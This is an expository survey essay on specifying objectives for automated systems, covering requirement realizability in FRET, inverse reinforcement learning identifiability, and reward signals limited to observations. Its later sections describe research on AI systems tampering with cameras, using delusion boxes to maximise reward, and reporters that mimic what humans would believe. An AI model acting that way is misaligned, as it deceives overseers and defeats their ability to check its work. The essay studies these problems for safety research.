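FRET, an open-source tool from NASA, translates requirements from a restricted form of English into temporal logic and checks whether they are realizable. Mavridou, in *Let's speak FRETish*, demonstrates it on an autopilot from a set of challenge problems by the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. One rule requires the autopilot to change from TRANSITION to STANDBY when the pilot is in control. Another requires it to change from TRANSITION to NOMINAL when the system is supported and sensor data is good. From TRANSITION, there are four cases:

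| Pilot in control | Supported, with good sensor data | Required next state |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | neither rule applies |
| yes | no | STANDBY |
| no | yes | NOMINAL |
| yes | yes | both STANDBY and NOMINAL |

Each rule looks sensible alone, and the pair would pass a satisfiability check, which needs only one case where the rules don't conflict. The pair fails the realizability check because the environment controls the conditions and can produce the last row, where the autopilot would have to enter two states at once, which it can't do. The two rules therefore form an unrealizable core.

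The designer could give the pilot priority by adding "and the pilot is not in control" to the second rule, or could assume that the last row never occurs. Either change makes the pair realizable. But Bloem and colleagues warn that a program from their method can behave arbitrarily once the environment breaks an assumption, so under the second change the autopilot could do anything when a pilot takes control of a healthy aircraft.

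The English rules are also ambiguous. Mavridou asks whether such a rule applies every time its conditions hold or only when they become true, and whether the change must be immediate. The rule's author has to settle both points before there is a formula to check.

### Passing for the wrong reason

A program can satisfy the requirement "every request eventually leads to a grant" because no request ever arrives. Beer and colleagues studied this problem, called vacuity, in 1997. A common test replaces part of the requirement with something impossible, such as replacing "grant" with "false". If the program still satisfies the requirement, then passing the original check did not show that the program grants anything.

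Before a program exists, the corresponding question is whether a requirement affects which programs are acceptable. Ehlers and Raman call a part of a specification that has no such effect "inherently vacuous", and regard such parts as a common result of errors in the specification. The lift specification also has this fault, because a lift that visits every floor infinitely often automatically meets the three guarantees about answering requests. Deleting those three would change nothing. In *Spectra*, Maoz and Ringert (2019) describe a simpler check that highlights requirements that are trivially true or false.

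Vacuity can also hide a contradiction. As an experiment, FRET's developers took their rules for an aircraft that can hover, required it to fly faster than 30 knots in hover mode, and removed the rule that it starts in that mode. To their surprise, the specification was realizable, because a program could satisfy it by never entering hover mode. It became unrealizable when they restored the starting rule.

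A specification can pass all these checks and still omit something its author took for granted. Maoz and Ringert specified a Lego forklift that had to avoid obstacles, keep delivering cargo, handle cargo only at stations, and stop in an emergency. The specification was realizable, and the tool produced a controller that met it. But the controller tried to lift cargo while the forklift was already loaded, which destroyed the lifting mechanism. The specification had no rule against this, so Maoz and Ringert added one.

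*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* describes a milder case, an arbiter that meets its specification by granting access to two processes in turn, whether or not they have asked for it. Tools can look for some omissions that have a recognisable form. For example, Spectra can detect specifications that allow a controller to win by making the environment's assumptions fail, the fault that Conner and colleagues found in robot supervisors. But Ehlers and Raman acknowledge that their automatic reports cannot detect an engineer's misunderstanding of what the system is for. People who know the domain sometimes can, and the manufacturer's helpdesk quickly found errors in Bloem and colleagues' bus specification by reading an early version.

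Learned components are also poorly suited to requirements that must hold for every input. Mavridou describes ongoing work to add probabilities to FRET, so that users can require an aircraft to keep its turns within a limit with probability above 0.9999.

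## What observed behaviour reveals about a reward function, from 1999

Realizability checks need written requirements. A designer who can't write the objective down may still be able to show it by recording people who do the task well. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from such behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this problem to 1964, when Kalman asked whether an optimal controller's actions reveal the costs it minimises. The main obstacle is identifiability, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment and to different behaviour in another. A designer can identify much of this ambiguity before recording anyone.

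### Rewards that cancel along a path

The first important result came from work on a different problem. Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent during training, which is called shaping, and a careless addition can change what the agent learns. Suppose the can-collecting robot gets an extra point for each step towards its charger and loses nothing for stepping away. It can then earn points forever by pacing back and forth. (Some published rewards for self-driving cars contain unsafe shaping too.) Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this kind to extra rewards that lack a particular form:

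$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s is the state before a step, s′ is the state after it, and the potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Over two steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) = \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of the middle state cancels. On a longer path, the potentials of all states between the first and the last cancel too, which leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. The first term is zero if the path ends in a terminal state with zero potential, and it approaches zero on an endless path. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which no action can affect, so every policy's score shifts by the same amount and the optimal policies stay optimal.

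According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), potential-based rewards sum to zero around any loop when there is no discounting, so the robot gains no extra reward by pacing. The slides also state that an extra reward is safe in every environment if and only if it is a difference of potentials.

This helps a designer who wants to speed up training, but it also means that an observer cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, even with unlimited demonstrations.

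### Two reasons to press a button

Suppose a resident stands in a hallway with two buttons. The left button opens room A and the right button opens room B. The resident spends one step in the room, and then the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9, and the resident prefers the left button. A "room reward" of 1 for the step spent in room A could explain this preference. So could a "button reward" of 0.9 for pressing left, with no reward for being in either room.

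The second reward is a shaped version of the first, with a potential of 1 for room A and 0 everywhere else. Shaping adds 0.9 × 1 to the reward for pressing left and subtracts 1 from the reward for the step in room A, which cancels the original reward there. Now suppose an electrician swaps the wires.

| Wiring and choice | Return under the room reward | Return under the button reward |
|---|---|---|
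| Original, left | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Original, right | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped, left | 0 | 0.9 |
| Swapped, right | 0.9 | 0 |

The two rewards give identical returns with the original wiring but require opposite actions after the swap. A household robot that had learned the wrong reward would then take the resident to the wrong room every time.

This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which covers every environment. The theorem's extra reward is for a whole transition, in this case "press left in the hallway and arrive in room A". If the robot had learned the reward in that form, it would also earn 0.9 for arriving in room A by pressing right. But under the original wiring, pressing left always leads to room A, so the demonstrations can't show whether the 0.9 is for the press or the arrival.

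### Every reward that makes a policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward R depends only on the state, and call the policy's action in each state a₁. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under that action, and Pₐ the matrix under some other action a. The value of a state, meaning the expected return from it, is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

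$$V = R + \gamma P_1 V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_1)^{-1} R.$$

The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to a higher expected value at the next step, or P₁V ≥ PₐV, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives in a set of lecture slides. Substituting for V gives a linear condition on the reward:

$$(P_1 - P_a)(I - \gamma P_1)^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

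A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, because both sides are then zero. Every policy is equally good under that reward, so it "explains" any policy. For a resident who always presses left, the condition reduces to R(A) ≥ R(B), which holds whether room A's reward is equal to room B's or higher by any amount.

Ng and Russell therefore needed a further rule for choosing among the solutions, and they picked the reward that makes the demonstrated actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. According to the Brown University slides, this also requires a cap on the reward, since the margin could otherwise grow without limit, and a penalty on large rewards can favour simpler solutions. All the conditions are linear, so a standard linear program can find the answer. But the wide margin is a convention, and the behaviour gives no evidence that the person's preference is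 strong.

### An agent that fails on purpose

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the earlier assumption that the demonstrator is rational. It describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

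Any reward at all is then possible, because some planner turns it into the observed policy. Three pairs explain the resident who always presses left without telling the observer anything useful:

- The resident wants nothing, and has a planner that presses left whatever the reward.
- The resident gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.
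- The resident gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward.

More generally, define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). It acts on any reward as the original planner would act on the opposite reward. Applying it to −R reverses the sign twice:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

A rational agent that loves room A and a fully anti-rational agent that hates it therefore press the same button. Watching the resident in more houses doesn't reveal which agent it is, because they act alike in every house.

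When many explanations fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward turns any program for a compatible pair into a program for the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines also turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the three useless pairs, so those pairs are close to the minimum length. The true pair and its negative differ by two minus signs, so their shortest programs are almost equal in length.

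Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the useless ones. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of this effect for each kind of good, such as chocolate or wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so a reasonable account contains judgements that the policy alone does not determine.

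The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on that conjecture, but the problem it raises is easier to fix. The two explanations are almost equally simple, so even a weak assumption that people tend to further their own aims is enough to choose between them. That assumption doesn't help with the second pair in the list, in which the resident is perfectly rational and simply enjoys doing what they do.

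Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about rewards and rationality that observation cannot supply. They note that people constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes and often agree, so people must share some such assumptions. Most replies have made the assumptions about the planner more realistic. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews several. Evans and colleagues modelled people who overweight the near future, and Singh and colleagues modelled people who are sensitive to risk. Chan and colleagues tested many models from psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but improving the model reduces them. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step and had serious practical difficulties.

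A designer might also learn how people make mistakes by watching them in tasks where the aim is known, such as chess. The designer would then have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes elsewhere.

### What noisy choices add

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose better actions more often. One version gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions. The agent maximises its return plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the available actions. Its optimal policy is

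$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and V(s) is the value of the state, both including future bonuses. If λ is 1, the resident presses left e^0.9 ≈ 2.5 times as often as right, or about 71% of the time. The frequencies now show how strong the preference is, which the choices of a perfectly rational resident would hide.

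Cao and colleagues found every reward that is consistent with such a policy. Pick any function v that gives each state a number. Exactly one reward then produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. Substituting f into the equation for the agent's value function gives v as the only solution. For any solution, the largest difference from v is at most γ times itself, and the smallest is at least γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, both must be zero.

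The last two terms of the formula are potential-based shaping, with Φ = −v and an average over the possible next states, so shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in this setting. Counting the free numbers confirms this. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy's probabilities sum to 1 in each state, so it fixes k − 1 numbers per state and leaves n free, one for each state. Setting v to zero gives the reward λ log π(a | s), which describes an agent that ignores the future and gets more reward from the actions it takes more often. This agent is similar to the resident who enjoys doing what they do, but its choices are noisy.

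The formula supplies a reward for every policy that gives each action some probability, so demonstrations in one environment can never reveal that no reward expresses the objective. Suppose a person answers twice and always gives one A and one B, in random order. No reward on single answers expresses that objective. An observer who records single answers sees A half the time, and one of the formula's solutions is r(A) = r(B). That reward fits the recorded answers perfectly but wrongly implies that the person doesn't care which answer they give.

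A smaller class of rewards makes such a mismatch detectable. If the reward may depend only on the state, Cao and colleagues show that a suitable one exists only if some v satisfies, for every state s and every pair of actions a and b,

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(T(s' \mid s,a) - T(s' \mid s,b)\big)\, v(s').$$

Suppose the hallway has a third button, which also opens room A. The right side is zero for the two buttons that lead there, so the resident should press them equally often. If the resident presses one more often, no reward on states alone can explain the behaviour, and the designer needs a larger class of reward functions.

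### Watching in a second environment

The room reward and the button reward predict different behaviour after the wires are swapped, so watching the resident in the rewired house can tell them apart. Let b be how much more reward the resident gets from pressing left than right, and d how much more they get from being in room A than in room B. With λ = 1, the logarithm of the ratio of left presses to right presses is b + 0.9d under the original wiring and b − 0.9d after the swap. In the example, b + 0.9d = 0.9. If the resident now presses left only 29% of the time, b − 0.9d = −0.9, which gives b = 0 and d = 1, the room reward. If they still press left 71% of the time, b = 0.9 and d = 0. If they press each button half the time, they care about both, with b = 0.45 and d = 0.5.

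A second discount factor can also show whether the room or the button matters, without any rewiring. Suppose another resident has the same rewards but is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5. The logarithm is then b + 0.5d, so this resident presses left 62% of the time if only the room matters and 71% if only the button does. These predictions are much closer together than 29% and 71%, so telling them apart takes roughly twenty times as many observations.

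Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two agents with different discount factors or transition probabilities. If the two environments differ enough, in a sense they define exactly, either a single reward explains both agents' behaviour and is unique up to an added constant, or no reward explains both. The second outcome is useful to a designer because behaviour in a single environment can never show it.

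The theorem assumes that the entropy bonus describes the agents correctly. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) shows that the same condition works for a broad family of other bonuses. However, it doesn't extend to a "greedy" agent that always takes the best action, or to one that usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. In both cases, the observer learns only which action is best, because how often the agent takes the other actions doesn't depend on how much worse they are.

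### Deadlines and chessboards

One environment can be enough to infer the reward function if the agent has a deadline. In the last step there is no future to consider, so the agent's choices reflect only immediate rewards. The earlier a choice is made, the more future steps it takes into account. Comparing one agent's choices at different times therefore gives the same kind of information as comparing two agents with different discount factors.

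Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this case for entropy-maximising agents. If each action in a given state has only one possible outcome and the agent always starts in the same state, the probability of each path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. An observer can then use how often the agent takes each path to calculate the difference in total reward between any two paths. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means the observer can also recover the reward of each action in each state, up to a constant.

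Recovering the rewards of single actions from the rewards of paths is a problem in linear algebra. Without discounting, it can be set out as a table with a row for each possible path and a column for each state-action pair, where each entry is the number of times the path includes that pair. The rewards of paths determine the rewards of single actions if the table has full column rank, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others. The resident's hallway fails this test because it has only two paths but four state-action pairs (two button presses, plus a stay in each of two rooms), so two equations would have to determine four unknowns.

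Identification also fails in a larger example, where an agent on a chessboard must move to an adjacent square at every step and so alternates between white and black. If we add c to the reward of every white square and subtract c/γ from that of every black one, the changes cancel in each successive pair of steps, so the agent's behaviour cannot reveal whether it prefers one colour. Kim and colleagues' analysis uses the condition that the agent could be anywhere after some fixed number of steps, which is never true on this board. Letting the agent stay where it is removes the problem. Cao and colleagues show that if actions have deterministic outcomes and the agent can remain in its starting state and reach every other state within m moves, then any deadline of at least m + 1 steps is long enough to identify the reward.

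Randomness in the environment can hide preferences completely. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which every action leads to a random state, with all states equally likely. An agent might value one state 10 points more than the others, but no action makes that state more likely, so it chooses every action equally often, as it would if it valued all states equally. The observer's ignorance is harmless in that environment, but it would matter if the observer used the inferred reward somewhere the agent had more control.

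### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

A designer rarely needs to know the reward exactly. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a precise test for whether a source of data is sufficient for a given use. Let f(R) be the data that reward R would produce in unlimited quantity, and g(R) the thing the designer wants to compute from the reward. The data suffice when

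$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

The test requires that any two rewards the data cannot distinguish also give the same result in use. The resident's presses under the original wiring pass this test for finding the best button in the same house, but not for finding the best button after the swap. The framework also covers comparisons between trajectories, since two rewards that rank all trajectories the same way produce the same comparisons.

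Besides shaping, Skalse and colleagues identify an ambiguity when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for entering one room and 0 for entering the other have the same average as rewards of 5 for entering either, so the agent acts the same way under both. If a repair changes the odds, the action's average reward changes under the first pair but stays at 5 under the second.

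Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of shaping, this kind of redistribution between outcomes, and multiplication by a positive number. Their results imply the following for the standard models of behaviour.

| What the designer observes | Best policies in the same environment | Ranking of all policies there | Best policies after a change in transitions or discounting |
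|---|---|---|---|
| One optimal action in each state | not determined | not determined | not determined |
| Every optimal action in each state | determined | not determined | not determined |
| Noisy choices that follow a known model | determined | determined | not determined |

In the first row, the designer sees an optimal policy, but zero reward also fits that policy, and under zero reward even the worst policy is optimal. The ranking in the third column matters because training often stops before it reaches the best policy, and a reward that correctly identifies only the best policy may rank a bad runner-up above a good one.

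The last column shows what is guaranteed. Some learned rewards will work in a new environment, but the designer cannot assume this without further assumptions. The exception is a change in the starting state, which does no harm if the agent could already reach every state.

### How wrong the model of the person can be

The table assumes that the designer's model of behaviour is correct, which is never quite true for people. Skalse and Abate ask how far each standard model can depart from reality before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. Besides perfect optimality and the entropy model, they consider Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to

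$$e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)},$$

where Q* is the action's value if the agent acts optimally afterwards and β sets how consistent it is.

If the designer only wants the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model works for any person who gives each action some probability and takes the best actions most often, however they spread the rest of their choices. If the designer wants the right ranking of all policies, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β, and the entropy model only about λ. The assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no error.

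People don't always meet even the looser condition. If room A is a kitchen and the resident wants to give up snacking but goes there most evenings, a designer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that the resident wants to snack. The two noisy models also aren't interchangeable. An agent that maximises entropy may prefer an action with a lower return because it leads to states with more options, which violates the condition that the best action is the most frequent.

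Almost any model also fails if the designer gets the discount factor wrong. Suppose the resident's true discount factor is 0.9 and the designer assumes 0.5. One reward that fits the original presses gives 3.4 for pressing left and −5 for being in room A. With the assumed discount factor, pressing left is worth 3.4 − 2.5 = 0.9, as observed. With the true one, it is worth 3.4 − 4.5 = −1.1, so the right button becomes the better choice even in the house where the designer collected the data. Skalse and Abate prove the same for wrong transition probabilities. They find the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

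However, the theorem sets a stricter standard than most applications need, because *every* reward that fits the data must have exactly the right optimal policies. In the example, the choice reverses only if the penalty for room A is larger than 2.25, and an algorithm that favours small rewards would probably not pick such a reward. Skalse and Abate expect that a discount factor close to the true one will usually give a similar ranking of policies, though they did not prove this. They note that the discount factor does not matter if the designer knows that only one transition carries any reward.

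### Calculating the ambiguity in advance

None of these calculations about ambiguity needs the demonstrations themselves. They need the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and a model of how people choose. For two environments, the condition of Cao and colleagues is a set of linear equations in two unknown functions, w and w̃, where a tilde marks the second environment:

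$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') \;=\; \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s')$$

There is one equation for each state and action. The left side is a change to the reward that behaviour in the first environment cannot reveal, and the right side is a change that behaviour in the second cannot reveal. A solution is therefore a change that behaviour in neither environment can reveal. If w or w̃ is constant in every solution, observing people in both environments identifies the reward up to a constant. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 equations in 200 unknowns, which a laptop can solve in well under a second.

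For the hallway and its rewired version, the equations for the two rooms give w(A) = w̃(A) and w(B) = w̃(B), because the episode ends there. Subtracting the equation for the right button from the one for the left gives

$$-0.9\,\big(w(A) - w(B)\big) = 0.9\,\big(w(A) - w(B)\big),$$

so w(A) must equal w(B). The designer knows before anyone presses a button that watching both houses will separate the room reward from the button reward. The equations still allow the designer to add one amount to both buttons and another to both rooms. The reward is therefore not unique up to a single constant, but this freedom cannot affect any choice between the buttons.

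A designer can also use the same equations to identify a risk in observing people in the first environment and using the reward only in the second. Any change on the left that has no match on the right leaves the observed data the same but alters behaviour in the second environment. So if two environments differ enough that observing people in both would identify the reward, observing them in only one is risky.

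Passing the check exactly may not be enough, because estimates of policies and transition probabilities contain errors. Cao and colleagues recommend measuring the conditioning of the equations, which is how much a small error in the data can grow in the solution. They compare the largest singular value of the system with the second smallest, since constant functions always account for the smallest. In the hallway, the room preference d has a coefficient of 1.8 in the difference between the two wirings but only 0.4 in the difference between the two discount factors. The second comparison therefore needed many more observations.

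Other checks use only a map of the environment. Kim and colleagues give efficient algorithms that test whether rewards are identifiable in a model with deterministic transitions. For rewards that depend only on the state, Cao and colleagues give a test that a designer can sometimes do by eye. The designer links two states whenever the agent could go to either from some common state. If transitions are deterministic and the agent has no deadline, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when these links connect all the states.

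Recent work extends the theory to larger problems and finite data, but the ambiguity remains. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers continuous states and actions, and finds that in a fixed environment the reward can be identified only up to shaping and changes on events of probability zero. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to select one of the rewards that fit, and proves how quickly an estimate approaches it as the data grow. More demonstrations make that estimate more precise, but the person's actual reward may be another one that fits equally well.

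## Goals about the world when the signal sees only observations, from 2011

Demonstrations can leave a reward ambiguous even when the observer sees everything the person does. Most training signals are also limited to what cameras, sensors or human raters record, while the intended objective is usually about the world itself. If two histories of the world produce the same record but differ in value to the designer, any reward computed from the record will be the same for both.

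### A diamond and a picture of one

Suppose an AI system controls the locks and alarms of a vault that holds a diamond, and its reward depends on the video from a camera. In one history, the system keeps thieves out. In another, it slips a picture of the diamond over the lens between two frames, and a thief takes the diamond. Both histories produce the same video. Write O(h) for the record of a history h, V(h) for its value to the designer, and f for any function that turns records into rewards. Then

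$$O(h) = O(h') \;\Rightarrow\; f(O(h)) = f(O(h')), \quad \text{even if } V(h) \neq V(h').$$

Guarding the diamond and covering the lens get the same score under every f, so no f can express the objective. Storing the first answer fixed the two-answer example, but storing earlier frames doesn't help here because the complete videos match. A better judge doesn't help either. *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, a 2019 essay, describes a reward equal to the rating a wise person would give each camera image after long thought. Even that person can't tell whether an image is good without knowing what else is happening.

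The record must include everything the signal depends on. If the designer also logs the system's commands and penalises the one that moves the picture, the two records differ. The system must also be able to bring about the histories. A summary published with the essay describes a robot rewarded for seeing blue. If it can only move blocks, it may gather the blue ones as intended, but if it has a brush and blue paint, it can paint things instead. A reward that is adequate for a weak system can therefore be inadequate for a more capable one.

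### Agents that control their own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) considered an extreme case, a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace any observation before it reaches the agent's sensors. They asked which of four idealised agents would use it.

An agent that maximises reward would set its reward to the maximum, 1. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has the box but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), so the agent uses the box once

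$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If r̄ is 0.5, the agent has to be about 67% sure that the box exists. An agent with a goal defined by its observations would also use the box, if that is quicker than reaching the goal in the world. An agent that tries to predict its inputs would use it too, since it can feed itself a predictable sequence. An agent that seeks knowledge would not, because the box only shows it what the agent itself has programmed, but such an agent is little use to someone who wants a diamond guarded. Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments about agents with unlimited computing power, and few are strict proofs.

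### Sandwiches and apricots

Taylor and colleagues (2016) call objectives about the world "environmental goals". Their example is a system that should put a sandwich in a room. It learns from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. They compare three states:

- In state A, there is a sandwich in the room.
- In state B, there is a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and the person has been tricked into pressing the button.
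- In state C, the system has connected itself to a delusion box that simulates state A.

States A and B look the same now, but moving the camera would expose the picture. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest summarising each state by the features that best predict future observations, and rewarding states whose features are close to those of a known good state. This could separate A from B, but not A from C, because the box can imitate what would follow from any action.

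They suggest also looking at the past. Just before entering the box, the system could still have looked and seen no sandwich, so that moment has different features from state A. If features may change only slowly, the features of state C have to stay close to those of that moment, and therefore far from those of A. They had not formalised or tested this idea.

Arbital's *Environmental goals* proposes a test with an apricot on a plate. During early training, the designer restricts the system's actions so that it can get the reward only by supplying a real apricot. Later, the designer lifts the restriction, and easier ways to get the reward become available. A method passes if the system uses its new abilities to supply apricots more effectively. The designer could add a second signal that marks fake successes for a while, then switch it off in the hope that the system has learned to avoid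 fakes in general. The second signal can't be a permanent solution, because a capable enough system could interfere with it too.

### When the reward itself is corrupt

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved how badly an agent can do if it knows nothing about how its observed reward relates to the true one. In their model, each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns this into the reward the agent observes:

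$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

Regret is the gap between the true reward an agent collects and the most it could have collected had it known the environment. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function undoes the change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. For example, a house robot can stand in the shower, where water might be short-circuiting its reward sensor, or bake cakes. In one world, each step of baking is worth 1 and each step in the shower 0. In the mirror world, these values are swapped. A robot that bakes for k of its 100 steps has a regret of 100 − k in the first world and k in the second. At least one of these is 50 or more, which is half the worst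 possible regret of 100.

This theorem assumes that any corruption is possible, which is very pessimistic. But Everitt and colleagues also construct a class of much easier environments in which at most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. An agent that uses observed rewards only as evidence about true ones can still do almost as badly as possible. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best, but that state has the lowest true reward in another environment with the same observations. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the agent can lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step in the long run.

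Richer feedback can solve the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward for standing in the shower only while it is there, so it has no other evidence to check the faulty sensor against. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" if the agent can also learn a state's reward from elsewhere, such as a supervisor's evaluation or stories about how people behave. Suppose at most q states corrupt the feedback the agent receives there. The agent can learn the true reward if it can reach every state and can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer, so with one corrupt state, observing from three states is enough.

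The conclusion depends on the bound on q, which is plausible for a sensor fault that occurs only in the shower. The bound is less plausible for a supervisor who makes the same mistake about a state wherever the robot asks, or for a vault system that can cover all three cameras.

### Rewards that require an experiment

Sometimes the agent can check whether it has succeeded, but checking interferes with the task. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) describes an agent that pulls levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter shows the metal inside but also ruins its shape, so the agent has to keep it closed most of the time and work without seeing the result.

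Kosoy first shows that some rewards of this kind are impossible to learn. If every state looks the same and two hypotheses about the world call for opposite actions, no experience can favour one over the other. Kosoy therefore defines states by their observable consequences, so two states count as different only if some course of action would produce different observations. The reward must also vary continuously with the state, and the reward of a random mixture of two states must be the corresponding weighted average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that for every such reward, there is an experiment that eventually ends and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. Conversely, every experiment of this kind defines such a reward. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) also drops the assumption that an agent can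 always observe its reward.

In the vault example, opening the door and inspecting the diamond is such an experiment, so the designer can reward the diamond's presence even on days when nobody looks. But under Kosoy's definition, a real diamond and a forgery that no experiment could expose are the same state. Someone who still wants the real diamond rather than such a forgery has an objective outside this class of rewards.

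### Rewarding what the agent's model predicts

Another response is to compute the reward from the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. The vault system would evaluate a plan by what its model predicts will happen to the diamond. A plan to cover the lens would score badly, even though the predicted video looks fine. Taylor and colleagues trace versions of this idea to Dewey in 2011 and Hibbard in 2012. In Dewey's framework, the agent treats its observations as evidence about which states of the world are valuable. The designer has to specify what a state of the world is, which values are plausible before any observations, and how observations count as evidence for or against them.

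The approach needs an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. The designer also has to find the part of the model that represents the diamond, and a learned model might describe the vault as millions of unlabelled numbers.

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that it may be unclear what the designer should look for. People value latent variables, which they infer but don't directly observe. They want a stranger to be happy, for example, and not just to look happy. These variables belong to a person's own model of the world, which may be wrong. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, their value refers to nothing real. An AI system that adopts the person's model may predict poorly, but a better model may not contain the things the person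 values.

Wentworth doesn't think this happens with every concept. Any good model of the Earth would probably include trees, because examining one tree helps predict others. Diamonds seem more like trees than like ghosts, so the harder problem in the vault case is probably finding the right variable.

The essay also shows how asking people to compare outcomes can go wrong. Suppose a person ranks possible worlds using pictures that an AI system shows them. They rank a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but don't notice killings that the pictures omit. The system may infer that the person wants killings kept out of the news.

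### Asking the model whether the diamond is there

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned the search for the right variable into a training problem. The vault example comes from their report. In their system, a predictor forecasts what the camera will show after a sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out the actions whose videos look best. To forecast the video correctly when a thief tampers with the camera, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The designer therefore adds a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

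The designer can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, such as clumsy break-ins that they fully understand. Two reporters do equally well on them:

- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

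The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, so they have the same loss. Their answers differ when tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the designer most needs the truth. A single labelling mistake would favour the human simulator, because it would reproduce the mistake.

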